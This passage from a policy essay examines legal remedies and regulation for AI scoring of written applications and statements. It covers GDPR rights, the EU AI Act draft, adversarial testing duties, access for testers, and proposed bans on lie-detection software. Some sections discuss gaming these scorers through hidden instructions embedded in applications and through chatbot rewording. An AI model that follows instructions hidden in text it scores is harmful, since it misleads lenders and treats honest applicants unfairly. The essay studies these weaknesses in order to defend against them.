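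| Can she... | In Vienna | In Denver |
|---|---|---|
| learn why she failed? | Yes, with an explanation of how the lender used her data | Yes, the specific main reasons |
| see the score? | Almost certainly, as part of her personal data | Perhaps, if an outside agency supplied it |
| have a person reconsider? | Yes | Not under federal law; from January 2027 under Colorado's law, if it covers her lender |
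| correct the translation? | Yes, if it got a fact wrong | Uncertain; Colorado's new law may help |
| rely on a duty to test translations? | No specific duty; a general one from December 2027 | No |

Under the GDPR, Leyla can have a factual error corrected, such as the software turning "my hours were cut" into "I cut my hours". But there may be nothing inaccurate to correct if the software kept her meaning and only made the sentence stiff. In Nowak, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant, the Court of Justice held that written exam answers are personal data, but that candidates can't use the right to correction to improve wrong answers afterwards. A lender could argue that the right doesn't extend to improving style either. Leyla has a better argument for contesting the decision itself, because two faithful versions of the same explanation led to opposite results.

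The applicant would first need to know that the translation affected the outcome. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, she could then ask how much a change in her data would have changed it. The lender might discuss only her income and debts, but she could reply that her words are also personal data, which the software used. No ruling has required a lender to test other wordings for an applicant, though a lender that runs a paraphrase check would already have the answer.

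The AI Act may eventually help people like Leyla more than its wording suggests. Under the European Commission's draft, software that translates applications for public benefits is exempt, because translation is an unavoidable step that doesn't decide the case. But the draft also treats linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision, so a translator that feeds a scorer would count as part of the high-risk system. From December 2027, the provider would have to consider how translation errors affect the score. If Leyla had translated the text with her own chatbot, the chatbot wouldn't be part of the lender's system, and the provider would have to account for translation errors as a variation in what applicants write.

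Discrimination law offers her another route. If the software regularly marks down translated texts, it may disadvantage people by national or ethnic origin. She can't prove this with her own two scores, because she would need results for many applicants, which the lender has. Whether unintended effects should count at all is also disputed in the United States. Mills reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcement against such effects contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. State law can go further. The same month, a federal judge let California discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplies screening software, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

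So Leyla has a fair chance of getting her case reconsidered, at least in Vienna. But no rule that applies in December 2026 specifically required either lender to find out beforehand how translation affects its scores.

### Should a published adversarial test be compulsory?

A legislature could close that gap by making institutions test each scoring model with reworded, translated and manipulated texts, and publish the results. New York City already requires employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. That audit compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would probably miss a model whose scores can change when one flattering sentence is added to a text.

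The case for such a test is that accuracy on ordinary texts is almost no guide to how easily a score can be gamed, and buyers and applicants have no other way to find out. In their credit study, Niewzwaag and colleagues concluded that testing a defence against a single attack overstates a model's resilience, and they recommend stress tests with several attacks. A company that can choose its own test is likely to pick the one its defence was designed for.

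Opponents object that tests cost money, which burdens a small lender more than a large bank. They also point to the strong political resistance such duties met in Colorado, where impact assessments were among the first requirements to be dropped. Finally, they argue that a published result might help attackers and might also go out of date quickly, because attackers adapt. Nolte and colleagues consider it infeasible to anticipate every attack.

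Publishing only failure rates, and not the edits that worked, would give attackers little help. That test results go out of date is a stronger objection, but it supports repeating the test after each change of model or rubric. Cost is a good reason to limit the duty to consequential decisions, but not to drop it for them, since anyone who can afford to run a scoring model can afford to run a few hundred reworded texts through it. Some of the test texts would have to stay secret, because providers could train their models to pass a fixed public test.

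### Access for independent testers

Who runs the test may matter as much as what it contains. Under the AI Act, providers will mostly test their own credit and hiring systems. Outside researchers can test openly available models, as most of the studies of gaming did, but they seldom get to test the systems that institutions use. Spain's interior ministry withdrew VeriPol, citing the tool's lack of validity in court, but even then it refused a newsroom's request for usage data.

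Institutions have reasonable objections to opening their systems to testers. Real applications contain private information, the model may be a trade secret, and a tester who can query it without limit can also work out how to mislead it. These are better reasons to set conditions on access than to refuse it. For example, a tester can use invented applications and work under a confidentiality agreement on the institution's own computers.

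EU law already has two models for such an arrangement. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court had an authority or judge examine the alleged trade secret in place of the customer. A similar rule for scoring systems could let an accredited tester examine the model and publish its failure rates. The AI Act gives researchers no such general right, though national authorities can examine systems themselves. That is enough only if the authorities have the staff and expertise to find weaknesses that the provider missed.

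### Who answers for a gamed score?

An applicant who invents a job to get a loan has lied, whether a person or a program reads the application, while one who corrects her spelling has done nothing wrong. Hidden instructions are harder to judge. They may contain no false statement, but an applicant who adds them hides them because human readers would object. A lender could reasonably reject such an application if its rules allowed this and someone first checked where the text came from, because a résumé service or a downloaded template may have inserted the instructions without the applicant's knowledge.

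An applicant who has a chatbot make a true account sound more sincere falls in between. Institutions may see this as cheating, because it makes the score less informative for everyone. The applicant can answer that she kept to the facts and that nobody told her which style the software scores highly. The European Commission's draft weakens the institution's position further, because it leaves outside the high-risk category tools that give loan applicants "dynamic feedback" on how their answers may affect the chance of approval. A lender that offered such a tool for free text would be giving applicants a score after each attempt, which is what attackers need, and could hardly blame applicants for using it.

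The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the system's resilience and the deployer responsible for using it properly. This division is sensible because the provider can retrain the model and the deployer can decide how much weight to give the score. If an applicant is truthful and the score still misleads the lender, the fault lies mainly with the choice to treat wording as evidence. Blaming applicants would also give institutions less reason to look for better evidence.

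### Whether to ban some uses

Critics of automated lie detection want it banned, not just tested and safeguarded. They argue that accuracy of about 74% is too low to put anyone under suspicion, that an honest person can't prove her wording misled a model, and that liars will use chatbots to get past it. They also argue that classing such a tool as high-risk makes it seem respectable. There is a precedent for a ban in US federal law, which since 1988 has barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and staff. The law covers polygraphs and any "similar device" used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. Whether that includes software that scores a written answer is debatable.

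The main argument against a ban is that human judgment may be worse. In the VeriPol test, both officers disbelieved far more of the honest victims than the program did. People will still judge credibility without the software, and a model's error rate can at least be measured. A broad ban might also prohibit useful tools, such as a program that compares a statement with phone records. And staff might secretly paste statements into a chatbot, which would be harder to supervise than an official system.

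But the officers in that test, like the program, had only the text, whereas real officers can investigate. The comparison therefore supports giving officers time to check facts more than it supports scoring words. It also suggests a narrower ban, on treating someone as a liar because of a score based on wording alone. The police could still use software that checks statements against evidence, and could still investigate complaints they had other reasons to doubt. This rule would be easier to defend than a ban on all credibility software, because it would forbid only judgements that a paraphrase can reverse. The current EU draft doesn't make this distinction. Its entry on the reliability of evidence lists agreement with verified facts alongside a statement's internal consistency, though a good liar can improve only the consistency by rewriting.
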